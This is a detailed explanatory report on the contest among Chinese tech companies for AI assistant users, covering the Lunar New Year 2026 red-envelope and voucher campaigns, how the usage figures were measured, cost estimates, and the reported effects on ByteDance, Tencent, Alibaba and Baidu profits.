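# China's contest for AI app users and ByteDance's 2025 profit

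## The companies, their free AI apps and how users are counted

Profit at ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, fell by more than 70% as it spent heavily on artificial intelligence, according to April 2026 Chinese media reports cited in Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026). As context, Semafor described a domestic contest in which technology companies care more about adding users than about making money, and cited the hefty giveaways AI firms used to attract sign-ups at Lunar New Year. The size and cause of the fall are disputed. In a reply reported in The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, a ByteDance executive attributed part of it to the accounting for preferred shares and options. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta* cites figures from the technology site The Information that show profit rising in 2025.

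The companies are competing for users of AI assistants, apps in which a person types or speaks a request and a language model writes an answer, runs a search or makes a picture. ChatGPT is the best-known example outside China. In China the main ones are Doubao (made by ByteDance), Qwen (Alibaba), Yuanbao (Tencent), Ernie (Baidu) and DeepSeek (from the company of the same name). The basic versions are free.

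### What pays for a free assistant

ByteDance is the youngest of the four large companies and the only one without a stock market listing. Gordon (2025) writes in *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* that Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started it in a rented Beijing apartment in 2012 and had a first hit with the news aggregator Toutiao. The short-video app Douyin followed in 2016 and its international version, TikTok, a year later. ByteDance makes most of its money from the advertising and shopping that run alongside the videos, and 董 reports that Douyin still brings in more revenue than any other part of the group. ByteDance does not publish its results, but the media estimates that Gordon collected put its annual revenue at $155 billion, almost $40 billion of it from outside China, and its 2024 profit at $33 billion. The company runs Doubao and also sells other businesses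 access to its models through a cloud service, Volcano Engine.

Alibaba makes most of its money from online shopping. Users of Qwen, its AI assistant, can now reach Alibaba's food delivery, travel booking, event ticketing, two kinds of supermarket and the payment app Alipay from the chat box, according to Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs. The assistant runs on a family of models also called Qwen. Developers can freely download and modify these models (Fortune, 2026), whereas ByteDance does not release most of its own.

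Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China uses, which had 1.45 billion monthly accounts in September 2026. Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026) reports revenue of 207.3 billion yuan for the quarter ending that month, including 66.5 billion from games, 43.0 billion from advertising, and 63.7 billion from payments and services to businesses.

Baidu runs China's leading search engine and sells advertising around it. In 2023 it became the first of the big platforms to release a product like ChatGPT, though Pekingnology repeats a common joke that Baidu starts early but arrives late. Unlike the others, DeepSeek is a small research laboratory. It charges other companies for access to its models and has no shop, search engine or messaging service whose earnings could fund a free app.

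Such earnings matter because an assistant costs its owner money every time someone uses it. Running a trained model to produce an answer, which engineers call inference, occupies expensive chips, so costs rise with use. ByteDance's models were processing 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion by September. A token is the unit of text the industry uses to measure usage, roughly a short word or part of one. Unless the app charges its users or shows them advertisements, the rest of the company has to cover the cost.

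Tencent's figures give a rough idea of how large that bill can be. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, after the company's usual adjustments, was 68.1 billion yuan, down 6% from a year before. Without the new AI products it would have been 83.3 billion, up 8%, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). If both figures use the same adjustments, as their growth rates suggest, the new products reduced the quarter's profit by about 15 billion yuan. Yuanbao can account for only part of that, since Tencent's newer AI products also include WorkBuddy, an office assistant that uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance doesn't publish the figures needed for the same calculation.

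A parent company can also support an app without spending cash. When Tencent promotes Yuanbao inside WeChat, it gives up space that it might have sold to another advertiser, and that lost revenue never appears in its accounts as marketing. Some AI spending also directly helps a company's older businesses. Tencent told investors in May 2025 that AI had "already contributed tangibly" to its advertising and its long-running games (Fortune, 2025). Its domestic games revenue had just grown by 24%. A company's total AI spending is therefore a poor guide to what it spends on a free chatbot.

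### The contest up to January 2026

ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, some months after Baidu's Ernie Bot. By May 2024, Doubao had overtaken Ernie Bot in popularity (Zhang, 2024, *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, Bloomberg).

Start-ups also competed for users, and much of the competition was through advertising. Chinese AI companies spent more than 500 million yuan ($70.2 million) promoting chatbots and other AI apps in the third quarter of 2024, according to an estimate by the marketing analysts AppGrowing, reported by Jiang in *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads, report finds*. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, accounted for 200 million yuan of that total. Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi assistant and has no comparable platform, accounted for 150 million.

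These figures are estimates, since the companies do not disclose their spending. AppGrowing combines an advertising platform's published earnings with outside data on the platform's daily users, the number of advertisements they see and the price of showing an advertisement a thousand times. It uses these to estimate the platform's advertising income and the advertisers' placement plans for the period, from which it calculates what each advertiser spent. AppGrowing calls the results "for reference" only. This caution is sensible because large advertisers negotiate discounts that outsiders cannot see, and market prices are a poor guide to what it costs ByteDance to advertise Doubao on Douyin, since it owns both.

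Then DeepSeek upset the order with hardly any advertising at all. Its app went to the top of Apple's free download chart in China in late January 2025 and was still there a month later, TechNode (2025) reported. The attraction was a model that matched ChatGPT, by Gordon's account, from a tiny laboratory with far fewer resources. The research firm iResearch tracks how many devices run each app in a month, and its figures, as 李 (2025) presents them, show how quickly the market moved:

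| App (owner) | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.9 million | 88.3 million | 105.5 million |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 48.2 million | 59.1 million | 74.1 million |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0.9 million | 14.1 million | 42.9 million |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 17.0 million | 20.7 million | 20.7 million |
| Wenxiaoyan, formerly Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 8.4 million | 8.1 million | 9.0 million |
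| Tongyi, later Qwen (Alibaba) | 2.6 million | 3.0 million | 3.4 million |

李 concluded that the technology had not settled and that a breakthrough by one start-up could wipe out its rivals' commercial gains. DeepSeek's row in the table fits that conclusion, but Yuanbao's complicates it, because Tencent had no breakthrough of its own. Tencent added DeepSeek's model to Yuanbao on 13 February, alongside its own model, Hunyuan, and advertised heavily.

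The campaign began in earnest two days later. Lu writes in *Riding the DeepSeek wave* that Tencent bought space on the video site Bilibili and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, used WeChat, and paid for the advertisements that Baidu shows to people who search for "deepseek". Lu thought Tencent was trying to gain time for Hunyuan to improve. Tencent ran 55,000 advertisements for Yuanbao between 18 and 23 February, 345% more than in the previous six days, according to the marketing-data firm DataEye, cited in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Yuanbao AI Assistant Outpaces ByteDance, MoonShot Rivals for Downloads*. That was still below the earlier peaks for Doubao and Kimi. Yuanbao passed Doubao in the download chart on 22 February and DeepSeek on 3 March.

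By March, Yuanbao accounted for 26% of AI app advertising in China, measured by number of advertisements rather than cost, according to DataEye figures published in China Innovation Watch's *AI apps battle for China’s mobile mindshare* (2025). Quark, which Alibaba ran alongside its other AI app, Tongyi, had 24%, and Doubao had 13%. Kimi had almost stopped advertising and dropped out of the list of most-downloaded apps, but the number of devices running it was the same in March as in February. DeepSeek's new downloads fell from a peak of more than 3 million a day in February to 500,000 in March, while the number of devices running it rose. Downloads count only new installations, so they can fall sharply even when the number of people using an app holds steady or grows.

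It is uncertain how much Tencent paid for all this. A second report by TechNode (2025) gave 2.81 billion yuan for 27 days of advertising, but that may be a tenfold error, since it is more than five times AppGrowing's estimate for the entire industry over three months of 2024. Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users* (2025), drawing on the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, put Yuanbao's marketing at nearly 6 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. Tencent spent 11.5 billion yuan on selling and marketing across all its products in the third quarter of that year. At that rate, Yuanbao would have taken about a quarter of Tencent's selling and marketing spending over those six months, which is high but possible.

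Alibaba was a minor presence among AI assistants until it relaunched its app under the Qwen name in November 2025. The app had passed 30 million monthly users by January 2026, and Yuanbao had nearly 33 million the previous September, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Doubao was far ahead of both. It passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and insiders told 36Kr that it had done so with less marketing than any other ByteDance app of that size. Those other apps include the likes of Douyin, so the comparison doesn't show how much Doubao's marketing cost. On 25 January 2026, Baidu and Tencent announced the cash they would hand out over the coming holiday.

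### What a user count measures

Reports on the contest often cite daily, weekly and monthly active users, which are the numbers of different people who open an app at least once in a day, week or month. Someone who opens Doubao thirty times in June counts once in its monthly total. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the app after a stated time, often 30 days.

Suppose an app has 100 regulars who open it every day. On 1 March, 900 new people install it to claim a free cup of tea. Ninety of them keep opening it daily, and the other 810 never open it again after that day. The app has 1,000 daily users on 1 March and 190 on 31 March, and its weekly count for the last week of the month is also 190. Retention at 30 days is 90 out of 900, or 10%. But the monthly count for March is 1,000, which the company could accurately report in April. A monthly total that includes the days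 of a promotion is a poor measure of how many lasting users the promotion won, and a daily total from the promotion itself is even worse.

The numbers also depend on who is counting. A company can use its own server records instead of estimating, but it chooses which number to release, which day to take it from, and what counts as using the assistant, and nobody outside the company can check.

Independent trackers have to estimate app use without the companies' internal data. One common method is a panel, a sample of people whose phones report which apps they open. Sensor Tower, an international market-data company, recruits its panel through its own apps, whose users agree to share data in return for using them. If 12% of a panel opens Doubao in a month, the tracker estimates that about 12% of the country's smartphone users did so, after correcting for differences between the panel and the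 population. Without that correction, a panel with too many students would overstate the use of an app that students like. QuestMobile is a Beijing firm whose panel supplies many of the figures in Chinese reporting. Its *Company Profile* lists Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among the users of its data but does not explain how it draws its sample. AICPB, a site that ranks AI products every month, produces its own estimates. Two trackers with different samples and corrections will report different figures for the same app in the same month, even if both are careful.

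Published user counts often measure different things. QuestMobile's total for "AI-native" apps, meaning apps built around an assistant, excludes AI features inside other apps and assistants that phone makers build into their devices (TechNode, 2026). iResearch's table for early 2025 counts devices, so a person who uses DeepSeek on a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. A year later, iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) ranked companies on a broader measure that combines use through apps, use through websites, and private individuals' direct use of the models through programming interfaces. For Doubao in late 2025, Gordon gives 157 million monthly users and Pekingnology gives 170 million, and gaps of that size are common. Changes over time in one tracker's figures are safer evidence than comparisons between different companies' announcements.

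Baidu's user count depends heavily on how a user is defined. Its Ernie Assistant had a reported 202 million monthly users at the start of 2026, which would put it ahead of Doubao. Pekingnology points out that these are people who were already using Baidu's search service, whose app has some 700 million monthly users, and pressed the Ernie button there. Baidu's separate assistant app was running on 9 million devices in March 2025, by iResearch's count. Some of the difference reflects ten months of growth, but most of it probably comes from counting people who pressed the button.

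## What the companies gave away at Lunar New Year 2026

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February in 2026, early in a nine-day public holiday. People traditionally give each other cash in red envelopes. Chinese apps have handed out digital ones as a promotion since 2014, when Tencent used the custom to sign people up for mobile payments. In 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance used the holiday to promote their AI assistants. Each company encouraged people to use its assistant in a particular way, hoping they would keep using it that way after the giveaways ended.

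### Baidu and Tencent

Baidu's campaign was the first to start, on 26 January, and the last to end, on 12 March. It offered 500 million yuan ($72 million) in cash through its search app and the separate Ernie app. To earn a share, people collected virtual cards, guessed passwords, or used AI features such as photo recognition and video generation, according to Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), an app-market firm's review of the campaigns. The largest red envelope was worth 10,000 yuan. Because its search app was already so widely used, Baidu had little need to persuade people to install anything and instead wanted them to press the Ernie button in the search app.

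On 10 February Baidu announced that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since the campaign began, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). Use of image generation had risen 50-fold and video generation 40-fold. Baidu had reported 202 million users at the start of the year. Four times that would be about 808 million, more than the search app's entire audience, so Baidu must have started from a smaller base or changed what it counted. The separate Ernie app never reached a million daily users during the holiday, by QuestMobile's count.

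Tencent's campaign for Yuanbao started on 1 February with 1 billion yuan in cash. Anyone who opened the app could collect a basic red envelope every day. Users could earn more draws by completing AI tasks, and got one for each friend they invited. The tasks included asking Yuanbao to debunk a health rumour forwarded by an older relative, or to estimate the calories in a New Year feast. Some red envelopes opened only when the user recited a line of poetry, solved a maths problem or, for the Year of the Horse, shouted "giddy-up" at the phone. The top prize was a "Little Horse Card" worth 10,000 yuan.

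Tencent wanted people to use Yuanbao in conversations with friends and family. Its campaign promoted Yuanbao Pai, a group chat that includes the assistant, so anyone in the group can ask it to check a claim or plan a trip. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, told employees he hoped to repeat the success of WeChat's red envelopes a decade earlier.

Users had made more than 3.6 billion draws by midnight on 17 February, according to Tencent figures in Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*. Even if Tencent had given away the entire billion yuan through those draws, the average would have been 0.28 yuan per draw, or about four US cents. The small chance of winning a large sum attracted users, and activity peaked at midnight because people stayed up for the new day's draws. About 34 million people claimed red envelopes that others had shared,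 averaging about six each.

Tencent also counted more than a billion AI creations, and the most popular were pictures about getting rich. It is hard to know how many people wanted the picture and how many wanted the extra draw. The campaign reached well beyond the big cities, where people tend to take up new technology first, and 49% of active participants lived in third-tier cities or smaller places.

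The sharing caused trouble with Tencent's own WeChat, which prohibits outside promotions that reward people for passing on links. Huang (2026), in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, describes family groups and homeowners' groups filling up with Yuanbao links, and members leaving or being removed as a result. In an internal letter that the news site The Paper reported on 2 February, Tencent argued that the campaign differed from the promotions WeChat banned because people could collect the basic red envelope without recruiting anyone. They did, however, have to recruit others to get the extra draws.

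On 4 February, the first day users could withdraw their winnings, WeChat stopped opening Yuanbao's links. It said it had received complaints that the app's tasks and red envelopes were leading people to post links to groups too often. Users then had to copy a link into a browser to claim their money. Tencent soon replaced the links with passwords, short pieces of text that people could share in a chat without triggering the restriction. Yuanbao had topped Apple's free download chart for five days when Qwen displaced it on 6 February.

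WeChat applied the same rule to Tencent's competitors. It blocked links to Baidu's and Alibaba's promotions, as Chen reported in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (2026). The rule made it harder for all the companies to spread their offers by word of mouth.

### Alibaba's free tea

Alibaba announced its Qwen campaign on 2 February and opened it on 6 February. At 3 billion yuan ($430 million), it was the company's largest Spring Festival campaign yet, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026). Most of the offer came as shopping vouchers. Anyone who installed or updated the app received a voucher for 25 yuan ($3.60), about the price of a cup of coffee. People could spend it at more than 300,000 tea and coffee outlets, including the chains Heytea and Luckin, or on holiday goods from Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. They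 had to place the order inside Qwen's chat box, because Alibaba wanted them to get used to asking a chatbot to buy things.

Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, was among those who tried it, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). A customer types something like "I want to order a milk tea", Qwen suggests drinks from nearby shops, and the customer picks one and says how they want it made. For Alipay users, Qwen already has the delivery address and can take payment with a single tap, so the whole purchase takes place in one conversation. After getting his tea, Li went back to Doubao, his usual assistant.

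He could have collected much more by referring new users. Each time a user persuaded someone new to join, Alibaba gave each of them another 25-yuan voucher. A user could collect up to 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan in total, with one for updating the app and 20 for referrals.

A second offer opened on 14 February, the day China's market regulator summoned seven platform companies and warned them against excessive competition. It lasted three days and provided up to ten more vouchers per person, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days*. People could spend these on cinema tickets, hotels and flights as well as food until 30 April. The ten vouchers were worth 250 yuan, so one person could collect up to 775 yuan, or about $112, across the two offers.

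Reaching that maximum required about 30 successful invitations. Each one could cost Alibaba 50 yuan in vouchers, split equally between the sender and the new user. The maximum excludes prizes that depended on luck. Alibaba planned cash red envelopes of up to 2,888 yuan, and anyone who recruited three friends in a day entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan.

Few people can have come close to the limit of 31 vouchers, and most customers seem to have behaved more like Li. Users placed about 200 million orders through Qwen between 6 and 23 February, and Alibaba told shareholders in its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) that about 140 million people had made a first AI-assisted purchase by the end of that month. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures imply fewer than one and a half orders per person.

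Customers placed a million orders through Qwen within three hours, five million within five hours and ten million within nine. The demand overloaded Qwen, and people in several parts of China could not open the campaign page. Alibaba said it was urgently adding computing resources. An unnamed member of the Qwen team later told Deep News that first-day orders were ten times the company's forecast.

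On 8 February Qwen's account on the social network Weibo announced that the app was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. The app temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. Reuters journalists tried to buy things through it the next day, but it repeatedly refused, citing the number of participants (*Qwen hits capacity*, 2026). This was awkward for a promotion meant to show that a chatbot could handle everyday shopping. Alibaba moved the vouchers' expiry date from 23 to 28 February, and then to 3 March, to give people time to spend the ones they already held.

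The orders overwhelmed some of the shops too. A photograph in Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) shows delivery drivers lined up outside a tea shop in Zhengzhou on the first day, and GDN Online reported that shops in various parts of the country had to close. The shops probably struggled because customers chose the same popular chains at the same times of day. Spread evenly, ten million orders would have come to only about 33 per participating outlet over nine hours, which most tea shops could manage.

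Drinks made up about half of the 200 million orders. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which reports on a review by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, lists 55.2 million milk teas, 35.2 million fruit teas and 11.4 million coffees. Flight orders rose by 540% from the month before, and orders for tickets to tourist attractions rose by 2,429%. These increases seem less dramatic because Alibaba had connected its travel service to Qwen only in mid-January.

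The campaign reached some people who might not otherwise have tried an AI assistant. Nearly half of the orders came from county towns and rural areas, and more than four million customers were aged 60 or over. But a voucher could cover the full price of a drink, so an order is weak evidence that the customer wanted an AI to do the shopping.

Alibaba also advertised on television, though on much smaller shows than the one ByteDance had secured. It sponsored New Year galas in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, where Qwen ordered a takeaway in a comedy sketch and appeared alongside a magician, according to Pekingnology.

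### ByteDance at the Spring Festival Gala

The Spring Festival Gala is the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show and China's most watched television programme. The 2026 show, on 16 February, had an average audience of about 325 million at any given minute, according to official figures. ByteDance's Volcano Engine was its exclusive AI cloud partner. The company's models translated song lyrics during the show and helped produce the stage visuals. The hosts repeatedly urged viewers to open Doubao.

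ByteDance announced its giveaway on 10 February, after the other three campaigns had begun. It ran a cash draw from 13 to 16 February, with red envelopes worth up to 8,888 yuan ($1,288). On the night of the show, Doubao users could also win one of more than 100,000 technology prizes. The Information lists humanoid robots, drones, 3D printers and electric cars among them. At least some of the car prizes let the winner use a vehicle but not own it, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026).

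Several of the prizes used ByteDance's technology. Doubao's model provided the voice of the robots, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and powered the assistants in the Audi and Mercedes-Benz cars. The giveaway therefore advertised ByteDance's models to manufacturers as well as the free app to the public.

Viewers used Doubao to make New Year greetings, short videos or festive profile pictures of themselves. Pekingnology compares the habit ByteDance wanted to encourage to sending a sticker in a chat, which people do without thinking of it as using AI. Almost everyone in China sends greetings that evening, and ByteDance, unlike Alibaba, did not need to connect its app to shops or delivery services.

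ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, probably for the whole of New Year's Eve. Most accounts of its announcement give that period, including KrASIA's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* and Caixin Global's report, but Pan and Goh, writing for Reuters, attribute all the interactions to the hours of the show. QuestMobile estimates that about 144.5 million people used the app that day, which works out at roughly 13 interactions each.

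Users made more than 50 million profile pictures and 100 million greetings. Together these were less than a tenth of the interactions, although a single picture may have taken several attempts. Prize draws and ordinary questions could account for much of the rest, but the published figures don't separate them. People also had new ByteDance models to try that week. The company released Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model that attracted worldwide attention, on 12 February, and an upgraded Doubao model two days later.

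ByteDance's systems were busiest when a host opened a second round of audience participation. They processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute, about three times the per-minute average implied by the company's daily total the previous September. A company needs enough chips for such a peak even if it lasts only a few minutes. ByteDance could presumably use the same chips for other work afterwards, so the cost of one evening's computing is hard to separate from the cost of running Doubao all year.

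A fifth app, Afu, did well with a smaller offer. It is a health assistant from Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay. Users who registered during the holiday received 16.8 yuan in their Alipay accounts, and the app appeared in a Gala sketch about a blood-pressure monitor. On 17 February it topped Apple's free download chart in China, ahead of Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen. Diandian Data counted more than 9.6 million downloads over the festival period. If every download had led to a registration payment, the total would have been about 160 million yuan, a small fraction of what Alibaba spent on Qwen.

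### What the campaigns cost

The lowest published total is 4.5 billion yuan ($649 million), which *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026) cites from Bloomberg. It combines the budgets that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced before or at the start of their campaigns, so it excludes ByteDance and anything the other three spent beyond their original plans.

Morgan Stanley put the total at more than 8 billion yuan. Its estimate includes ByteDance and counts cash, order subsidies, media exposure and companies' promotion of their assistants inside their other apps. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) gives a total of the same size but describes it as spending on red-envelope incentives, a much narrower category. The marketing-data firm DataEye put the total for Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao alone at more than 10 billion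 yuan, according to Diandian Data.

| Company (assistant) | Announced budgets | Morgan Stanley | DataEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3 billion yuan | over 5 billion | 6 billion |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | not included | well over 1.5 billion | 1.5–2 billion |
| Tencent (Yuanbao) | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Baidu (Ernie) | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | not included |
| Sum of the parts | 4.5 billion | over 8 billion | 8.5–9 billion |
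| Total as reported | 4.5 billion | over 8 billion | over 10 billion |

The parts of DataEye's estimate add up to less than its total. Adding Baidu's 500 million yuan would bring the sum to 9.5 billion at most. DataEye may have counted other costs that Diandian Data did not list, or it may have rounded up generously. Without an explanation for the difference, the parts are a better guide than the total.

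Most of the gap between 4.5 billion and 8 billion yuan comes from Alibaba. Morgan Stanley multiplied about 200 million Qwen orders by 25 yuan to get 5 billion, then added an unspecified amount for brand advertising. Customers had placed about 120 million orders by 12 February, before the second offer began. At 25 yuan each, those orders would have cost 3 billion yuan, the entire original budget Alibaba had announced.

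The calculation assumes that every order used a voucher and that customers used each voucher's full value. But some people probably paid for later orders themselves, some teas cost less than 25 yuan, and the shops may have covered part of the discount. So 5 billion yuan is best treated as a rough upper estimate of what the vouchers cost. It excludes television sponsorship and cash prizes.

Alibaba's accounts are consistent with a bill of this size but cannot confirm it. Sales and marketing expenses were 53.4 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, up from 36.2 billion a year earlier, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The company attributed the increase mainly to its rapid-delivery business and the cost of winning users for Qwen, without giving a figure for either. The division that contains Qwen lost 21.2 billion yuan, compared with 9.8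 billion in the previous quarter, but it also includes supermarkets, logistics, maps and games, so the increase cannot all be attributed to Qwen. Alibaba deducts some delivery subsidies from revenue instead of counting them as marketing, and it may have treated part of the voucher bill the same way.

The campaign is even harder to see in Tencent's accounts. Selling and marketing costs rose 44% from a year earlier to 11.3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of AI apps and new games, according to Longport. But that was slightly less than the 11.5 billion yuan Tencent spent in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no holiday giveaway. The billion yuan in red envelopes was a large sum for a single app, but it fit within Tencent's normal marketing budget.

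ByteDance's share is the least certain because the company publishes no accounts to check it against. Morgan Stanley valued the prizes alone at about 1.5 billion yuan. That is an average of 15,000 yuan for each of the 100,000 prizes, which seems high because they included smart speakers as well as robots, and some people who won cars could only borrow them. Manufacturers might also have supplied products cheaply in return for publicity. But the figure leaves out the cash red envelopes and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the Gala. DataEye's range of 1.5 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $220 million to $290 million, is plausible, but the true amount could be lower or higher.

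None of the published breakdowns lists the cost of inference for the extra requests. Adding it would not link the giveaways to the reported fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit, because the company announced its campaign in February 2026 and nearly all of the cost would belong in that year's accounts.

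## The case that the contest for users is harmful

Critics argue that Chinese technology companies are paying for users who may never earn them any money, and that this is reducing their profits. Semafor presented ByteDance's reported fall in profit as a sign of financial difficulty across China's technology industry.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. When smartphones were new, a company could spend heavily to attract users and recover the money from advertising, because serving one more person cost almost nothing. An AI assistant costs more to run as more people use it, and unlike a messaging app, it doesn't become much more useful as more people join. By this reasoning, a company that wins the contest also faces higher costs.

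Chinese officials have a broader complaint about what they call involution (*neijuan*), competition so intense that it uses up resources without benefiting the competitors. The news site Jiemian's *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies* adds that such competition squeezes the merchants who sell through the platforms.

### How matching subsidies can leave both companies worse off

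Suppose companies A and B offer equally good assistants to 200 million people, and each person will eventually bring 50 yuan of profit to the company whose app they use. If neither company runs a giveaway, each has 100 million users, worth 5 billion yuan. A holiday giveaway costs 2 billion yuan. If only one company runs one, 50 million people switch to its app. If both do, nobody switches. The table shows what each company earns, in billions of yuan, after paying for any giveaway.

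| | B gives nothing | B spends 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives nothing** | A earns 5.0, B earns 5.0 | A earns 2.5, B earns 5.5 |
| **A spends 2 billion** | A earns 5.5, B earns 2.5 | A earns 3.0, B earns 3.0 |

Whatever B does, A earns half a billion yuan more by spending. The same is true for B, so both spend, and each earns 3 billion yuan instead of the 5 billion it would earn if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could agree to stop, but competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or discounts, which helps explain why critics look to regulators.

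The outcome changes if the giveaways attract people who had never used an assistant. If the two companies split 80 million newcomers equally, each would gain another 2 billion yuan and recover the whole cost of its giveaway. With more newcomers than that, both would make a profit.

Whether the users stay also matters. A company that runs a giveaway alone has to keep at least 40 million of the 50 million people who switch, or it loses money even though its rival did nothing. If most of them leave, the giveaway is a bad investment, and the company can stop it without waiting for anyone else. Yicai Global describes this kind of mistake when it complains that the campaigns brought only short-lived traffic. Its point about computing costs is more serious, because if serving a user costs more than the user ever brings in, the 50 yuan becomes a loss and the company is better off without that user.

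Real companies are also less alike than A and B. Alibaba was trying to catch up with Doubao, so it had more to gain from a large giveaway than ByteDance did.

### What Tencent and Baidu reported

ByteDance's three large rivals publish accounts, so readers can check whether profits fell and whether AI promotion was responsible. The table covers the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when most of the holiday spending took place. Amounts are in billions of yuan, with figures from a year earlier in brackets. Baidu does not report marketing separately, so its marketing figures include administration.

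| Company and quarter | Operating profit | Profit for shareholders | Marketing | Management's main explanation for the change in marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Oct–Dec 2025 | 60.3 (51.5) | 58.3 (51.3) | 13.0 (10.3) | Promotion of AI apps and games |
| Tencent, Jan–Mar 2026 | 67.4 (57.6) | 58.1 (47.8) | 11.3 (7.9) | Promotion of AI apps and games |
| Alibaba, Oct–Dec 2025 | 10.6 (41.2) | 16.3 (48.9) | 71.9 (42.7) | "User experiences" in Chinese e-commerce |
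| Alibaba, Jan–Mar 2026 | −0.8 (28.5) | 25.5 (12.4) | 53.4 (36.2) | Rapid delivery and winning users for Qwen |
| Baidu, Oct–Dec 2025 | 1.5 (3.9) | 1.8 (5.2) | 7.4 (6.7) | Money it expects customers not to pay |
| Baidu, Jan–Mar 2026 | 3.2 (4.5) | 3.4 (7.7) | 4.9 (5.9) | Smaller expected losses of that kind, lower staff costs |

Tencent's profit grew, which does not fit the claim that profits suffered. Profit for the final quarter of 2025 rose 14% even though marketing spending rose 26%, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). In the quarter of the giveaways, profit rose 21%, according to its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026). A one-off charge of 4 billion yuan a year earlier inflated that growth, but profit still rose 11% on the company's adjusted measure.

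Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the quarter grew to 75.6 billion yuan, but it would have reached 84.4 billion without the company's new AI products. Yicai Global uses the 8.8 billion yuan gap as evidence of what the contest for consumers costs. But Yuanbao is only one of the five products behind that gap, and the others include tools for programmers and Tencent's own language model.

Changes in the gap are more informative. Tencent's published growth rates imply that the gap was about 3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 and about 7 billion in the fourth. It therefore grew by less than 2 billion yuan in the quarter of the giveaways, and the red envelopes could account for about half of that growth. By the third quarter of 2026, with no holiday campaign, the gap had reached about 15 billion. Most of the cost evidently comes from building and running AI products all year, which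 fits Yicai Global's argument about computing better than its argument about giveaways.

Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on AI products in 2025, and its president, Martin Lau, expected to more than double that in 2026, using earnings from older businesses. Lau told investors that this spending was "upfront investments", distinct from ongoing operating expenses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (2026). His description fits the cost of developing a model better than the cost of answering users, which recurs with every request. Shareholders are already bearing some of the cost, since Tencent signalled that it would probably buy back fewer of its own shares, as KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026) notes.

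Baidu's profit fell sharply, but its accounts offer little evidence that AI promotion was the cause. Baidu (2026) attributed the increase in selling and administrative costs in the last quarter of 2025 mainly to expected credit losses, or money that customers owe and may not pay. Selling and administrative costs then fell by a third in the quarter of the giveaways, despite the 500 million yuan campaign for Ernie. In its report on that quarter, Baidu (2026) does not mention the campaign when explaining its costs.

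Much of the fall in Baidu's profit came from outside its main business. Profit for shareholders in the first quarter of 2026 was 4.3 billion yuan lower than a year before. Interest, investment gains and similar income fell by 3.9 billion yuan, while operating profit fell by 1.3 billion. A smaller tax bill offset part of these declines. Revenue from Baidu's traditional advertising business also fell by 29%.

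The annual figures are even easier to misread. Baidu's profit fell 76%, from 23.8 billion yuan in 2024 to 5.6 billion in 2025, after it wrote down its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion. Its selling and administrative costs rose by only 2.2 billion yuan, or 9%, that year. Baidu attributed part of that increase to "channel spending", which probably includes payments to promote its apps.

### Alibaba's two subsidy wars

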